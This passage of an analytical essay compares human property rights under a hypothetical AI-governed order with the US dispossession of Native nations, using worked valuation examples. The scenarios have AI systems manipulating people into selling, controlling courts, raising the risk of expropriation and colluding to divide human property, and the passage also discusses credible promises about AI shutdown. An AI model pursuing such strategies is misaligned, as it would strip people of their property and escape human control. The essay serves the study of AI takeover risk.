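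A ban on free sales could begin as protection for sellers, as the Crown's restrictions of 1763 partly did. Very persuasive AI systems might talk people into selling their homes for far too little. Requiring people to sell only to a single public buyer would then be a reasonable response, but it would also leave them without competing offers.

If an AI institution held the ultimate title, AI systems could buy and sell the right to take over a house once the family living there left. American speculators traded preemption rights in much the same way in the 1790s. The family might notice nothing at first. But buyers who had paid for a house they couldn't yet use would have a reason to support policies that encouraged people to leave.

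A legal person can still have a guardian. The Whanganui River is a legal person, but human guardians act for it because it cannot speak for itself. Humans under AI guardianship could object to a decision and still be unable to stop it. In *Lone Wolf*, the Supreme Court described the sale of the Kiowa and Comanche reservation as a change in the form of their investment. An AI trustee that sold a family's house and bought bonds for the family could describe that sale the same way.

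Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will not understand laws that AI systems write. The Cherokee had a different problem in 1831, when they had a very able lawyer but the Court dismissed their suit. Similarly, an excellent AI lawyer would not help a human whom the courts refused to hear.

### The value of a right that might end

An owner can lose money before anyone takes anything. Suppose a family owns a building that earns 100 a year indefinitely. The family discounts future income at 5 percent a year, because money is worth less the longer they wait for it. The building is therefore worth 100 / 0.05 = 2,000.

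Now suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that the AI order will extinguish the family's right without compensation, just after that year's income arrives. Let V be what the right is worth today. A year from now, the family will have received 100 and will have a 97 percent chance of still holding a right worth V, so:

1.05 × V = 100 + 0.97 × V

Solving for V gives 100 / (0.05 + 0.03) = 1,250. The family has lost 750, or 37.5 percent of the original value, although it still has the building and receives all the income. There is about a 54 percent chance that the AI order will leave the family's right alone for the next twenty years, and if it does, an observer could truthfully say that it had respected the right every day of that time.

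If the AI order pays half the original value when it extinguishes the right, the right is worth (100 + 0.03 × 1,000) / 0.08 = 1,625. The right is worth the same if the order promises the full 2,000 but is 50 percent likely to pay it. If the family were certain to receive the full 2,000, its right would be worth 2,000 again. Guaranteed compensation is therefore valuable even to owners who never lose their property.

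The effect of the risk also depends on whether the family can sell. If AI owners do not face the same risk, the building is still worth 2,000 to them. Several AI buyers bidding against each other should push the price close to that, so the family could avoid most of its loss by selling. If only one buyer is allowed, the family might accept anything above 1,250.

A sole buyer who controls the risk that a right will be extinguished can raise that risk to lower the right's price. If the right yields 100 a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, a 15 percent annual chance of extinguishment makes it worth 100 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 500. Georgia's laws put similar pressure on the Cherokee.

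Fear alone could have some of the same effect. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If enough people expected an AI order to take their property, they might sell it cheaply to AI buyers, causing the concentration of ownership they feared. Some of the Cherokee who signed the Treaty of New Echota had likewise concluded they would lose the land anyway.

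The AI order could try to remove the risk by promising never to extinguish anyone's rights, but such a promise would be hard to believe. Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse case and argue that, as AI systems became more capable, humans could not credibly promise not to shut them down arbitrarily. A right against arbitrary shutdown helps one side only at the other's expense, so the side that granted it would have a standing reason to take it back. The same reasoning applies if AI systems make the promise to humans. Salib and Goldstein add that no court could enforce an agreement by each side not to destroy the other, because after a breach the injured side would no longer exist to sue.

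The example assumes that the family cares only about money and that the risk never changes. Many people would not give up their home for its market price, just as the Sioux have refused payment for the Black Hills.

### How humans differ from the Cherokee

Humans wrote the existing property law and would enter an AI order as full owners under that law, whereas the Cherokee had no vote in the governments that defined their title. Assadi thinks starting in the same property system matters more than a difference in ability. He told Filan that a man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon works, yet Amazon does not take his property. But the seller and Amazon are both subject to courts that neither controls, while in an AI order, AI systems would also control the courts.

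A better reason to think this difference would protect humans is that an AI system that bought an office from a human would trace its title back through human deeds. If a court ruled that humans had never owned the office, the AI system's title would fail too. Marshall defended the discovery principle partly because settlers' property originated in it. In the early years of an AI order, the same argument would support human ownership.

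That protection might not last. Settlers' titles often depended on purchases from Native nations, yet in *Tee-Hit-Ton* the Court denied that these purchases had really been sales. Lawmakers in an AI order could similarly confirm every title that AI systems had bought from humans, and then weaken the titles humans still held.

AI systems also differ from settlers in that developers can try to make them value human interests. Assadi told Filan that Anthropic's model Claude "absolutely has that kind of a love of humans," by which he meant something like people's love of dogs. Filan replied that Claude's attitude is little evidence about other companies' models, and Assadi did not want to rely on it. Salib and Goldstein write that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals humans want.

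The history of Native title offers little guidance on this difference, because nobody designed the settlers. But Justice Joseph Story enforced land titles whose origin he condemned, which suggests that sympathy alone is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues raise the related problem that each AI system might do exactly what its users asked while the economy as a whole stopped serving people. Still, if developers could give almost every powerful AI system a lasting concern for humans, the comparison with the settlers would be much weaker.

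The Cherokee's main wealth was land that other people wanted to settle, whereas much human wealth is in company shares, which nobody can occupy. Assadi suggests that humans could own the companies that supply AI systems with data and computing power. If AI systems depended on those companies running well, seizing them could harm the AI systems themselves.

But a shareholder depends on the legal system more than a farmer does. If no court would enforce their rights, a Cherokee family could still plant corn until someone forced them off the land, but a shareholder could not make the company pay. Managers could also reduce the value of human shares without seizing any, by issuing new shares to AI owners. If this cut a human's stake by 3 percent every year, an income of 100 would shrink at that rate, and the holding would be worth 1,250. This is the same value as in the example of the building,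 although nobody would have extinguished the right.

When Native nations exchanged land for financial claims, the claims were often no safer than the land had been. The Dakota, for example, received little of their treaty money. People would still need land, food and energy to live, and if AI systems bid up the prices of these, owning shares would help only as long as the income from them kept up.

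Finally, the Cherokee ended up facing a single sovereign, while humans might deal with many AI systems that check one another. Assadi expects a future of many states with different mixtures of humans and AI systems. Some AI systems might defend humans to avoid becoming the next target, or to keep a rival from growing stronger.

Native nations did benefit from rivalry between powers. Before 1763 they could look to France for trade and arms, and some later looked to Britain. But after the War of 1812, Britain no longer gave the nations east of the Mississippi serious military support against the United States.

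Rivals can also cooperate at a weaker party's expense, as the European powers did under the discovery doctrine. Competing AI systems could similarly agree to divide human property among themselves, so that each homeowner would have only one possible buyer even if humans had several sovereigns.
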